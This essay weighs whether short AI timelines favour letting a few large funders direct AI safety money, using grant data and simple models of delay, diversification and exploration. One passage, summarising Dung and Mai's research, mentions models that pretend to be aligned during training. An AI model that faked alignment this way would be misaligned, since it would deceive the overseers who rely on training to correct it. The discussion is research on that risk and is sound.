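# Do Short AI Timelines Strengthen the Case for Centralized Funding Decisions?

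## What are AI timelines, and who decides where AI safety money goes?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Philanthropists have funded it from early on, starting with a small cohort of private donors, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Funding has since grown large. The main funders' expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a public digest of who gives what. More than half of that comes from one organization, Coefficient Giving.

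Many of the people who direct this money think AI may transform society within a few years. One response is to let a few well-informed funders decide quickly and make large grants. Critics answer that time pressure makes those funders' mistakes harder to correct, and that many separate funders can also move fast. "Short timelines" and "centralized" each have several meanings, and the conclusion depends on which ones a person has in mind.

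### What "short timelines" means

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a particular milestone. For funders, the milestone is usually transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A probability distribution is the best form for an estimate, because a single date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Someone has short timelines if they think the milestone will probably arrive within about five years.

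The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has relatively short timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean, roughly, that an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

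This was a large shift in a short time. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest of the three, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest cause of the shift was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

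Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave 2050 as its median date for artificial general intelligence. The panel's definition was demanding, requiring AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the METR assessment. Different milestones and different evidence therefore each explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but probably not all of it. Lee also points to the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

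METR's other November finding is about how fast models are improving. Its researchers measure how long a task takes a skilled human, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

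The growth rate looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The task lengths were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. It is also unclear how well benchmark tasks represent real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside AI companies and found the extrapolated lengths 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, at an 80 percent success rate. A funder can reasonably conclude that capabilities are rising very fast, but it is much less certain when they will become transformative.

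For a funder, though, the date of the milestone is only a proxy for the horizon, which is the time left for a grant to affect the outcome. An essay in the online publication Multiplier shows how much the two can differ. It starts from estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, of a 25 percent chance that AI fully automates AI research by September 2028 and a 50 percent chance by March 2031. Greenblatt places the important decisions about AI noticeably later, with 15 percent of their total importance before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent after that.

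The author then weights each period by how much difference an extra person's work would make. Because early work has fewer people on it and clearer targets, the author triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third. After rescaling to 100 percent, the share before 2029 rises from 15 to 44 percent and the share after 2036 falls from 40 to 13 percent. These adjustments come from a rough reuse of a 2024 survey inside Coefficient Giving, and the author concedes that they may be "totally wrong." Even after the adjustments, more than half of the weight falls in 2029 or later, so a funder who accepts these numbers has good reason to hurry but no reason to treat 2028 as a deadline.

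### Four things that "centralized" can mean

Centralized funding can mean that few people hold the money, that few people decide where it goes, that the money backs few strategies, or that it goes out in large grants. These often occur together, but each can occur without the others. Suppose a field has $100 million a year to give away. Each arrangement below is centralized in only one of these ways.

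| Arrangement | Holders of the money | Deciders | Strategies | Typical grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One donor gives 50 experts $2 million each to award as they see fit | 1 | 50 | Many | $100,000 |
| 1,000 donors pool their money, and three managers award it | 1,000 | 3 | Many | $100,000 |
| 100 donors decide separately, but all trust the same forecast and fund only the work it favors | 100 | 100 | 1 | $100,000 |
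| 20 donors each make a single grant, every one to a different kind of project | 20 | 20 | 20 | $5 million |

The 100 like-minded donors are the easiest case to overlook, because counting funders makes the field look diverse. If their shared forecast is wrong, all 100 will make a correlated error, which is a mistake repeated across many grants because the same people or assumptions guided them.

Real funders mix these features. In its main 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) drew on two donors, used twelve recommenders, and spread about $63 million over 115 grants, an average of roughly $550,000. The Astralis Foundation pools money from well over a dozen donors, and one team awards it. Coefficient Giving has few donors and makes very large grants, but its teams don't all plan around the same timeline. Its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*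 describes one team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years and others that hedge across different timelines.

The dispute about urgency is mainly about who decides. Funding is centralized when one or a few bodies decide where most of a field's money goes, and pluralistic when many funders can each approve grants without the others' consent. Either system can be fast or slow. The 50 experts in the example could each answer within a day while the three managers took a year, or the other way round.

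### The funders and their money

Manifund, which compiles the bulletin, is itself a small funder and runs a public platform for grant proposals. The table's figures are as of November 1, 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own projection |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate from partial announcements |
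| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target in hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its stated upper limit, for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | Target in a job posting |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Recommendations of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own expectation for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | About $15M | $40M | Private communication |
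| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Negligible | $11M | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | About $10M | Estimate from a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Ten months of donations, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | $1.2M | $4M | Estimate from the LTFF's remaining money |

Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, accounts for about 72 percent of the listed money in 2025 and 54 percent in 2026. By this measure, the field is becoming less concentrated even though its largest funder is more than doubling its giving. But Coefficient Giving's individual grants are getting bigger. Its main AI fund lists 189 grants in 2025, averaging $1.7 million, and 75 so far in 2026, averaging $3.2 million. These figures understate the change because the public list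 omits Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

The 2026 column contains informed guesses, and some have already changed substantially. The first edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from the summer of 2026, estimated Longview's giving at about $350 million by doubling its total for the first half of the year; the current figure is $200 million. SFF had planned to give $20–40 million but then recommended far more. For AISTOF in 2026, the bulletin lists $40 million, while Manifund's own grants database lists $25 million. Coefficient Giving's past totals also depend on what is included. Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 combines two Coefficient Giving funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving itself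 reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding that year, up from $168 million in 2024.

Some money is also counted twice. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which then makes its own grants. AISTOF pays some of its grants through Manifund. The LTFF, which closed in August 2026, put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which evaluators advise several donors at once. Manifund judges that the overlap doesn't change the overall picture much, which seems right given the amounts involved.

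A more serious problem in counting independent funders is that several rows share the same donors. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also funded $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's founding donor, funded the other $34 million. Both men also help fund Lightcone Commons. The thirteen rows therefore represent fewer than thirteen separate sources of money. How many separate deciders they represent is a separate question, because SFF and Lightcone Commons exist largely to let other people's judgments guide how their donors' money is spent.

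### From idea to payment

A grant starts with an idea and someone able to carry it out. That person can apply to a funder, then wait for a deadline or for someone to read the proposal. Alternatively, the funder can do active grantmaking, in which its staff identify a gap, design a project to fill it and recruit someone to lead it. Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic find most of their grants through their own research, so a founder whom their staff have not noticed may have no way to apply. A grantmaker then investigates the plan, the people and the budget, and somebody has to approve the grant. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, so many people within a single central funder can have a real say. After approval, the grant agreement and payment still have to be completed, and then the grantee has to hire.

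The decision delay is the time between when a project is ready for money and when it receives it, and any of these stages can account for most of that time. When a funder works in rounds, much of the delay comes from the schedule. SFF closed its main 2026 round to applications in April and published its recommendations at the end of September, though it also offers faster grants in between. When a funder works case by case, the main constraint is often the investigator's attention, and Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its impact. Payment can also come well after approval. Manifund cites a press report from September 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programs and had paid out nearly $200 million.

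### The question

Shorter timelines make each month of delay in a funding decision more harmful. A six-month wait uses up a twentieth of the time a project has to matter if that time is ten years, and a quarter if it is two. This gives every funder a reason to decide faster, but it does not by itself favor any particular funding arrangement. Comparing a fast central funder with many slow, small ones mostly shows the effect of speed rather than centralization.

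A fairer comparison assumes that each arrangement has first removed the delays it can avoid. Call the horizon *H*. Let *C(H)* be the good that the field's money does under centralized decisions, and *P(H)* the good it does under pluralistic funding. Both probably shrink as *H* shrinks, because grants have less time to work. Short timelines strengthen the case for centralization only if the ratio *C(H)/P(H)* rises as *H* gets shorter. It could rise if, for example, knowing which projects matter most becomes more valuable when there is no time to try everything. It could also fall, if a dominant funder's wrong bet does more damage when nobody has time to notice and correct it. Campos and Schiff give a reason to take that possibility seriously, which is that funders get little feedback on which strategies work because some of the harms the field worries about lie in the future. If the ratio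 stays about the same, short timelines are a reason for every funder to work faster but don't affect the choice between the two arrangements.

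## Why might urgency favor decisions by a few informed funders?

The argument for centralization begins with the cost of waiting. If little time is left, long consultation uses up time that projects need, and a few people who already know the field might choose well without it. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. A funding delay costs more when the horizon is short.
2. Consulting more people takes time.
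3. A few experts already know enough to choose well.
4. Large or coordinated projects need one funder who can commit to them.
5. So when the horizon is short, those few experts should decide where most of the money goes.

This argument is a reconstruction from statements by several people, most of whom were describing their own work or recruiting for it. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, comes closest to stating the whole argument. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he wrote that AI is changing faster than the world is preparing for it, and that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. He said that most of that money is held up because very few advisers can find and vet projects, and that Coefficient Giving's staff have more experience of this work than anyone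 else. He concluded that Coefficient Giving should hire more grantmakers, but did not argue that other funders should have less say.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a project does good at a steady rate from the day it receives its money until year *T*, and none after that. If the money is delayed by *d* years, the project loses *d/T* of its value.

A funder might accept the loss from delay in return for a better choice. Suppose a quick process pays out at once, while a slow one pays out after *d* years but picks projects that do a fraction *g* more good per year. If *T* years remain and the quick process's projects do one unit of good per year, the quick process produces *T* units and the slow one produces *(1 + g)(T − d)*. The slow process does more good only if *g* is greater than *d/(T − d)*. For a six-month delay, that threshold is 5.3 percent with ten years left and 33 percent with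 two. If 60 percent of the quick process's grants go to good projects, the slow process has to reach about 63 percent with ten years left and 80 percent with two.

But nobody knows *T* in advance. Another simple model assumes that transformative AI arrives at a constant rate of *h* per year, so the average wait is 1/*h* years. After a delay of *d* years, the chance that the project can still start in time is exp(−*hd*). If it can, the expected time left is still 1/*h*, because arrival doesn't become more likely as time passes in this model. The project therefore keeps a share exp(−*hd*) of its expected value, and the slow process has to choose projects that are better by a fraction exp(*hd*) − 1 to make up for the delay.

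| Time left | Value lost to a six-month delay | Improvement needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 years | 5% | 5.3% |
| Exactly 2 years | 25% | 33% |
| Exactly 1 year | 50% | 100% |
| 10 years on average, constant chance | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| 2 years on average, constant chance | 22% | 28% |
| 1 year on average, constant chance | 39% | 65% |

Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts for fully automated AI research happen to fit a constant yearly chance well. Counting from December 2026, his 2028 and 2031 dates both imply a rate of about 0.16 a year. At that rate, a project delayed by six months loses about 8 percent of its value, so a slower process has to choose projects that are about 8.5 percent more valuable to make up for the delay. Someone who thinks 2028 is a real possibility can still have good reason to spend six months on a decision, provided the extra time improves it enough.

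Some people's timelines are much shorter. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. He thinks that in many scenarios where the leading company fails to solve alignment, only a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months would avert catastrophe. He also thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on plans that will produce results too late. A project that has to succeed within a year loses half its value or more if it waits six months for money. Still, this is a case for particular strategies, and a hundred separate donors could fund them as well as one could.

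In both models, a project is also useful from the day the money arrives, but new organizations usually have to hire first. If an organization needs a year to get going and two years remain, a six-month delay takes half of its one useful year. But a six-month study that nobody needs for two years loses nothing by starting a year late. A funder would therefore do better to rush the projects with long start-up times than to rush everything equally.

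A delay can also prevent a project from starting. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, gives an example in *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Two researchers leaving a major AI company used a seed grant to start an organization, and Brewer thinks a slower funder would probably have lost them because both had other offers. This is good evidence for speed, but founders with other offers will turn down a slow funder regardless of how soon transformative AI arrives.

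### What Coefficient Giving did in 2026

In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, was not sure that its AI giving would grow much that year. He wrote in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that some teams would focus on creating organizations able to absorb large sums in 2027 and 2028, even if that kept spending from rising dramatically in 2026. By September, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

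Emily Oehlsen, the president, who oversees this work, gave two reasons for the hurry. One was that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. Her timelines had shortened because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and her own daily use of AI. She said she was uncertain, and that most of the work would be worth doing even if timelines are long.

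Oehlsen's other reason was that much more philanthropic money may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported Berger's projection that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic went public in November. Oehlsen wants AI safety organizations to grow now so that they can use such money well when it comes. Because hiring and planning take time, she values money now more than money in two years. This reason would apply even if transformative AI were decades away, so Coefficient Giving's expansion is only partly a response to short timelines.

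The changes were mostly about speed and size. Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and dropped steps that delayed grants, especially for proposals clearly above its bar. Most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from this year. In its quickest published example, it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, to help set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Existing grantees also got larger sums. Staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress, after encouraging both to plan on a bigger scale.

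Claire Zabel started Coefficient Giving's Short Timelines Special Projects team in 2025. The team finds and carries out new initiatives that she thinks would be especially helpful if transformative AI arrives soon, according to the staff profile *Claire Zabel*. Berger wrote in March that Zabel was building the team and sorting through possible projects. Its chief of staff and a senior program associate joined in May, according to the profiles *Moritz von Knebel* and *Rohan Subramani*. Berger also wrote that Coefficient Giving was spreading its bets and had no single theory of how to make AI go well.

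### Experts who go looking for projects

The claim that a few experts know enough to choose well rests partly on the information grantmakers have. Muehlhauser says that his colleagues have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, have seen the results, and have access to private information about grantees. Alex Lawsen, another grantmaker at the same organization, told 80,000 Hours that someone might see one organization from the inside by sitting on a board, but could see ten through grantmaking.

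Much of what informed funders know is hard to write down. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers seldom calculate cost-effectiveness and rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. A committee can't quickly absorb that knowledge, which is a reason to let the person who has it decide. This also calls for caution, because outsiders will find it just as hard to tell whether that person has good judgment.

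Active grantmaking is a stronger argument for expertise. Muehlhauser writes that his organization shifted toward it as its timelines shortened, because it had received no good applications to fill many of the critical gaps. His examples include a credible scorecard of AI companies, technology for verifying agreements, and more specialized outside auditors. A funder with only a few years may have to find people to do such work, rather than wait for someone to have the idea and apply, as it could with decades to spare.

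To start new organizations well, a funder's staff need to know what everyone else in the field is building. Otherwise they can't tell which gaps are real, and two funders who plan separately might try to recruit the same founder or start duplicate organizations. This is probably the best reason to think that informed central funders become more valuable as time runs short.

Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Muehlhauser's organization closed a public call for proposals to make room for it. People with ideas that the staff had not thought of lost one way to get funding. In September, Coefficient Giving launched another public call, for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* also uses talent scouts, pays a bounty for successful referrals, and holds pitch days and workshops with other organizations.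 That should bring in some people the staff don't know, though the staff still choose among them.

One reader of Muehlhauser's post, who had sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, doubted that grantmaking needs such rare expertise. SFF's temporary evaluators spend a month or two investigating, then direct millions of dollars to organizations that seem good and short of money. The reader argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that SFF is doing harm and should stop if it doesn't.

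Muehlhauser answered that he knew things about some of SFF's grantees that made him pessimistic about them, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have made the same choices. He gave no examples, so we can't tell how often private information would have changed a decision. His other answer is more convincing. He said his new hires would probably spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which take much more time and context than responding to applications. As far as he knew, almost all of SFF's grants were responses to applications.

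Even so, no single organization has all of this knowledge, and learning it takes less than a decade. Muehlhauser says that several people he hired during or just after university moved large sums and contributed to strategy within 18 months, although they had experienced colleagues to learn from. In 2025 Coefficient Giving lost three of its longest-serving thinkers on AI strategy, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. Berger was sorry to see them go but glad that outside research organizations such as METR could now host such work. Grantees also often know their own area better than the funder does, and Berger warned his staff against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors.

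### The Resolution grant

Some projects may be too large to fund through many small grants. The best recent example is Resolution, an alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. He launched it in June 2026, originally as Sequent, with colleagues from the institute and from Timaeus, a research group that had received an early regrant. The founders hoped to raise $100–150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

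Pirate Wires (2026) reported in July that Coefficient Giving had committed $160 million to Resolution. According to Resolution's announcement, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs. The base grant includes a small regranting budget for good alignment research elsewhere and for infrastructure that the whole community uses. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder, but Resolution plans to seek larger sums from a mixture of sources once it has shown that partly automated alignment research works. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation of the grant.

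Resolution's founders argue for urgency because they believe that superintelligence may arrive in the next few years and that the companies building it have faster feedback and more resources than academics and small nonprofits. They also worry that separate groups share ideas too slowly. In their launch post's example, organizations that exchange ideas every six months would get six exchanges if superintelligence were three years away, while researchers in one building can talk every day. A large organization can also spread the cost of good security over many lines of research, and AI companies may demand that security before they let outsiders use their most advanced models.

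These are reasons to have one large organization, but they don't show that it needs one large funder. One reason it might is the size of the sum, since only three of the thirteen funders on Manifund's list expect to give $160 million or more in total this year. Smaller funders could share the cost, but then the project would depend on several decisions. If it needs four funders, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all four agree is only 41 percent. Founders would also struggle to recruit people while part of the money was uncertain.

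A lead funder can ease this problem by committing first and leaving room for others to join, which is roughly Resolution's plan for its next stage. And few grants are anywhere near this size. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund has averaged $3.2 million a grant this year, which most of the funders on the list could pay alone. But very large grants still matter a great deal in dollar terms. The Resolution, Redwood and Epoch grants total about $300 million, some of it spread over several years, compared with the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

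A single funding decision can support several strategies. Resolution's research directors will have substantial autonomy over their teams' research, culture and hiring, although all of them report to Irving. The founders expect each research bet to be uncertain and want to run many in parallel. They also acknowledge that Resolution could harm the rest of the field, since experienced researchers who could found new groups are scarce and it may hire some of them. If funding Resolution proves to be a mistake, the field loses the groups those researchers might have founded as well as the money, and on a short horizon it may have little time to recover.

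### From speed to centralization

Central funders gain ground on a short horizon only if they are in fact faster, or if their advantage in judgment grows as time runs out. Suppose central and pluralistic funders have the same amount of money. Let *c* and *p* be the good that their projects do per year, and let *d*_C and *d*_P be their delays. The ratio between what the two arrangements achieve is then

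*C/P = (c/p) × (T − d*_C*)/(T − d*_P*)*

If the central funder takes six weeks and the others take six months, speed gives it an advantage of 4 percent with ten years left and 26 percent with two. If the delays are reversed, the central funder does 4 percent worse with ten years left and 20 percent worse with two. If both take six weeks, neither gains an advantage from speed, however short the horizon.

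The six-week figure is how long Resolution actually waited. But smaller funders are also trying to be quick. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals this autumn, Astralis Foundation and the funder Macroscopic promised final decisions within eight weeks, perhaps much sooner, on grants of mostly $100,000 to $2 million. With two years left, the difference between six and eight weeks is about 2 percent of the remaining time. Manifund says it can turn grants around in days. Promises and single cases don't establish typical speeds, and a large funder that is short of staff can keep applicants waiting a long time.

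Consultation takes time, but pluralistic funders can ask each other for advice without needing each other's consent. Suppose four funders all like a project, and each takes anywhere from 0 to 12 weeks to decide, with every length equally likely. One funder alone takes 6 weeks on average. If all four must agree, as on a committee, the project waits for the slowest, which takes 9.6 weeks on average. If any one of them can fund it and the founder applies to all four at once, the project waits only for the fastest, which takes 2.4 weeks on average.

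Coefficient Giving sped up partly by requiring fewer approvals for each grant and moving decisions closer to the grantmakers with the most context. Berger's March letter also describes giving more autonomy to staff lower in the organization. A central funder can therefore become fast, but Coefficient Giving did so partly by decentralizing internally, which would work just as well across separate organizations.

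Better judgment could still be a reason to let a few people decide, but short timelines strengthen that case only if *c/p* rises as *T* falls. If experts choose 20 percent better at every horizon, that is a good reason to centralize whether timelines are short or long. Their advantage would grow on short timelines if newcomers had no time to catch up, or if success depended on finding a few critical gaps in time. Both seem plausible, especially for active grantmaking. But nobody has measured the effect, and experience could also become less useful in a field changing this fast.

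Experts can also help without controlling the money. Muehlhauser says that Coefficient Giving already advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of whom can give billions. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's center on philanthropy, that she and Dustin Moskovitz always meant for other donors to use the research behind their giving. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF why it had not fully funded particular applicants, so that SFF could distinguish weak projects from those waiting in a queue. But funders can't share everything, because grantees tell them some things in confidence, and donors who all follow the same adviser risk making the same mistakes.

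## Does a short horizon make one wrong strategic bet more costly?

A funder whose strategy fails can try another only if there is time. Critics of centralized funding therefore argue that urgency is a reason not to centralize. If the field gets only one try, they say, that try shouldn't depend on one group's judgment.

### Trying again

Suppose each attempt to solve a problem takes two years, uses all the available money and has a 30 percent chance of success. In ten years, funders could make five attempts in a row. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent. In two years, funders could make only one attempt, so the chance of success is 30 percent.

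A wrong first choice also does more damage when the horizon is shorter. After one failure, a funder that started with ten years has four more attempts and a 76 percent chance of success, while a funder that started with two years has no attempts left.

The ten-year figure holds only if the funder recognizes each failure at once. If recognizing a failure takes two more years each time, only three attempts fit into the decade, and the chance of success falls to 66 percent. Feedback in AI safety is often poor, as Campos and Schiff pointed out, so a longer horizon may give funders fewer chances to correct mistakes than its length suggests.

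### Trying several things at once

A funder with two years left could instead back three different approaches at the same time. If each keeps its 0.3 chance and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. But splitting the money may lower each approach's chance. If each falls to 0.15, the chance that at least one works is 39 percent, still better than the 30 percent from funding a single approach, but if each falls to 0.1, it is 27 percent, which is slightly worse.

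The break-even point is the probability *p* at which three approaches do exactly as well as one:

*1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.3, so p = 1 − 0.7^(1/3) ≈ 0.112*

An approach that gets a third of the money therefore has to keep about 37 percent of its original chance of success. It needs slightly more than a third because two approaches sometimes succeed when one would have been enough.

Concentrating the money is better when a project achieves little until it reaches a certain size. Research that needs expensive computing or a large team might be like this, and Resolution's founders make a similar case for scale. Spreading the money is better if the first third of a project's funding would produce most of its progress, or if money isn't the main constraint. If Muehlhauser is right that donors have more to give than grantmakers can place, three approaches might each get all the money they can use, and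 the relevant figure would be closer to 66 percent than to 27.

The break-even point between spreading and concentrating is the same on every horizon. With ten years and five rounds, three approaches at 0.15 each per round give a 91 percent chance of success, compared with 83 percent for one approach at a time. Three at 0.1 give 79 percent. In relative terms, spreading at 0.15 improves the chance of success by 10 percent with ten years left and by 29 percent with two. At 0.1, concentrating is better, and its relative advantage grows from 5 percent to 11 percent, though in percentage points the gaps hardly change in either case. A short horizon therefore makes it relatively more important to choose correctly between spreading and concentrating, but it doesn't change which is better.

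Some advocates of diversification argue that short timelines call for many uncorrelated approaches instead of one theory of how to make AI go well. They worry that funders with plenty of money will overlook kinds of work that don't meet their usual criteria, such as projects whose value becomes clear only after they start. This argument has drawn little public discussion. It is plausible where a small grant can give a project a real chance of success, but short timelines alone don't establish it.

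### When all the approaches share an assumption

So far the three approaches have been independent, but they could all depend on one assumption, such as AI companies voluntarily adopting good safety methods. All three would then fail if that assumption were false. In the table below, each approach has the same overall chance of success as before, after accounting for the chance that the assumption is false. Putting all the money into a single approach gives a 30 percent chance of success in every row.

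| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Three approaches at 0.3 each | Three approaches at 0.15 each |
|---|---|---|
| No shared assumption | 66% | 39% |
| 75% | 59% | 37% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% |
| 40% | 39% | 30% |

In the last row, splitting the money among three approaches halves each one's chance of success and gives the funder little more protection than backing only one.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for this problem in alignment research. They start with ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time, and disaster requires all ten to fail at once. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, because the nine extra safeguards then add no protection.

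They then checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, including sudden jumps in capability and models that only pretend to be aligned during training. Three of the techniques are easy to adopt and train a model on feedback from people, another AI, or a supervisor less capable than the model. These three share almost all of their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalize from their alignment training in dangerous ways. The analysis is exploratory and rests on reasoning about each technique, not on experiments. Still, it suggests that a funder who backs three well-known lines of research could be making close to a single bet.

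Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favor techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail in the same way as everything else. Suppose two approaches each have a 30 percent chance of success, and both depend on an assumption that is 40 percent likely to be true. Together they have a 37.5 percent chance of success. Adding a third approach of the same kind and quality raises that to 39.4 percent. Adding an unrelated approach with only a 10 percent chance raises it to 43.8 percent instead, so the weaker project adds more than three times as much.

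### When a test is worth its cost

Bandit problems, another family of models, seem to support the opposite conclusion. In these problems, someone chooses repeatedly between options whose payoffs are partly unknown. Each choice yields a payoff and may also provide information about the options. That information is worth less when there are fewer remaining choices to use it on.

Suppose a funder has a familiar option that yields 0.5 per round and an unfamiliar one that yields 0.9 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0.1. Trying the unfamiliar option for one round reveals its yield. That round yields 0.34 on average, 0.16 less than the familiar option. The funder then keeps the better option, which yields 0.62 on average in each later round, 0.12 more than the familiar option. Testing therefore yields less in total than staying with the familiar option when two rounds are left (0.96 versus 1),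 but more when three are left (1.58 versus 1.5).

Bradt and colleagues studied the choice between one known and one unknown option in 1956, and *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) describes and extends their result. The best rule gives the unknown option a score, equal to its expected payoff plus a bonus for what the funder might learn, and picks that option as long as the score exceeds the known payoff. For normally distributed payoffs, Lattimore's bounds imply that the bonus is roughly proportional to the uncertainty about the option and grows very slowly with the number of rounds left, approximately as the square root of that number's logarithm. Going from a hundred rounds to fifty therefore changes the bonus little, but going from three to one removes it.

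People also seem to explore less when they have fewer choices left. Warren, Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, had 22 volunteers play a gambling game while testing a drug's effect on their choices. On their first free choice, the volunteers picked the option with the lower expected payoff 39 percent of the time when they had six choices, and 33 percent when they had only one and so could not use what they learned.

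This strengthens the case for a few experienced funders, because they are most likely to know which options already work. But whether a test is worth running depends on the number of rounds left, not the number of years. If a trial takes six months, two years allow four rounds, enough to make the test in the example worthwhile. In *Committing Bandits*, Bui, Johari and Mannor found that the best length for an experimental phase grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. A shorter horizon therefore means fewer tests, but the number of tests should fall by a smaller proportion than the time available. Their result describes long horizons, so it is only a loose guide for a funder with two or three rounds left.

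The funder in the example also has a familiar option that is fairly good. If that option yielded 0.3 instead of 0.5, the unfamiliar option, which averages 0.34, would be the better choice even in the final round. Since nobody has a proven way to align a superintelligent system, some parts of AI safety may be closer to this second case.

### Learning and hedging

The two kinds of model reach different conclusions because they count different benefits of trying several approaches. In the bandit problem, the funder tries one option at a time to make better choices later. In the parallel model, the funder succeeds if any approach works, and nobody has to know in advance which one will. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) says that running several approaches at once can provide better information, keep options open or hedge against a bad result. Only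 the first two benefits require time for a later decision.

As time runs out, there is less value in trying approaches one at a time and learning from each, and funding several at once may become more valuable because there is no longer a chance to try again. Funding several only helps if someone recognizes the successful approach in time to use it. And if projects' benefits simply add up, with each one reducing the risk a little, three projects that each have a 0.1 chance of success are worth as much on average as one with a 0.3 chance.

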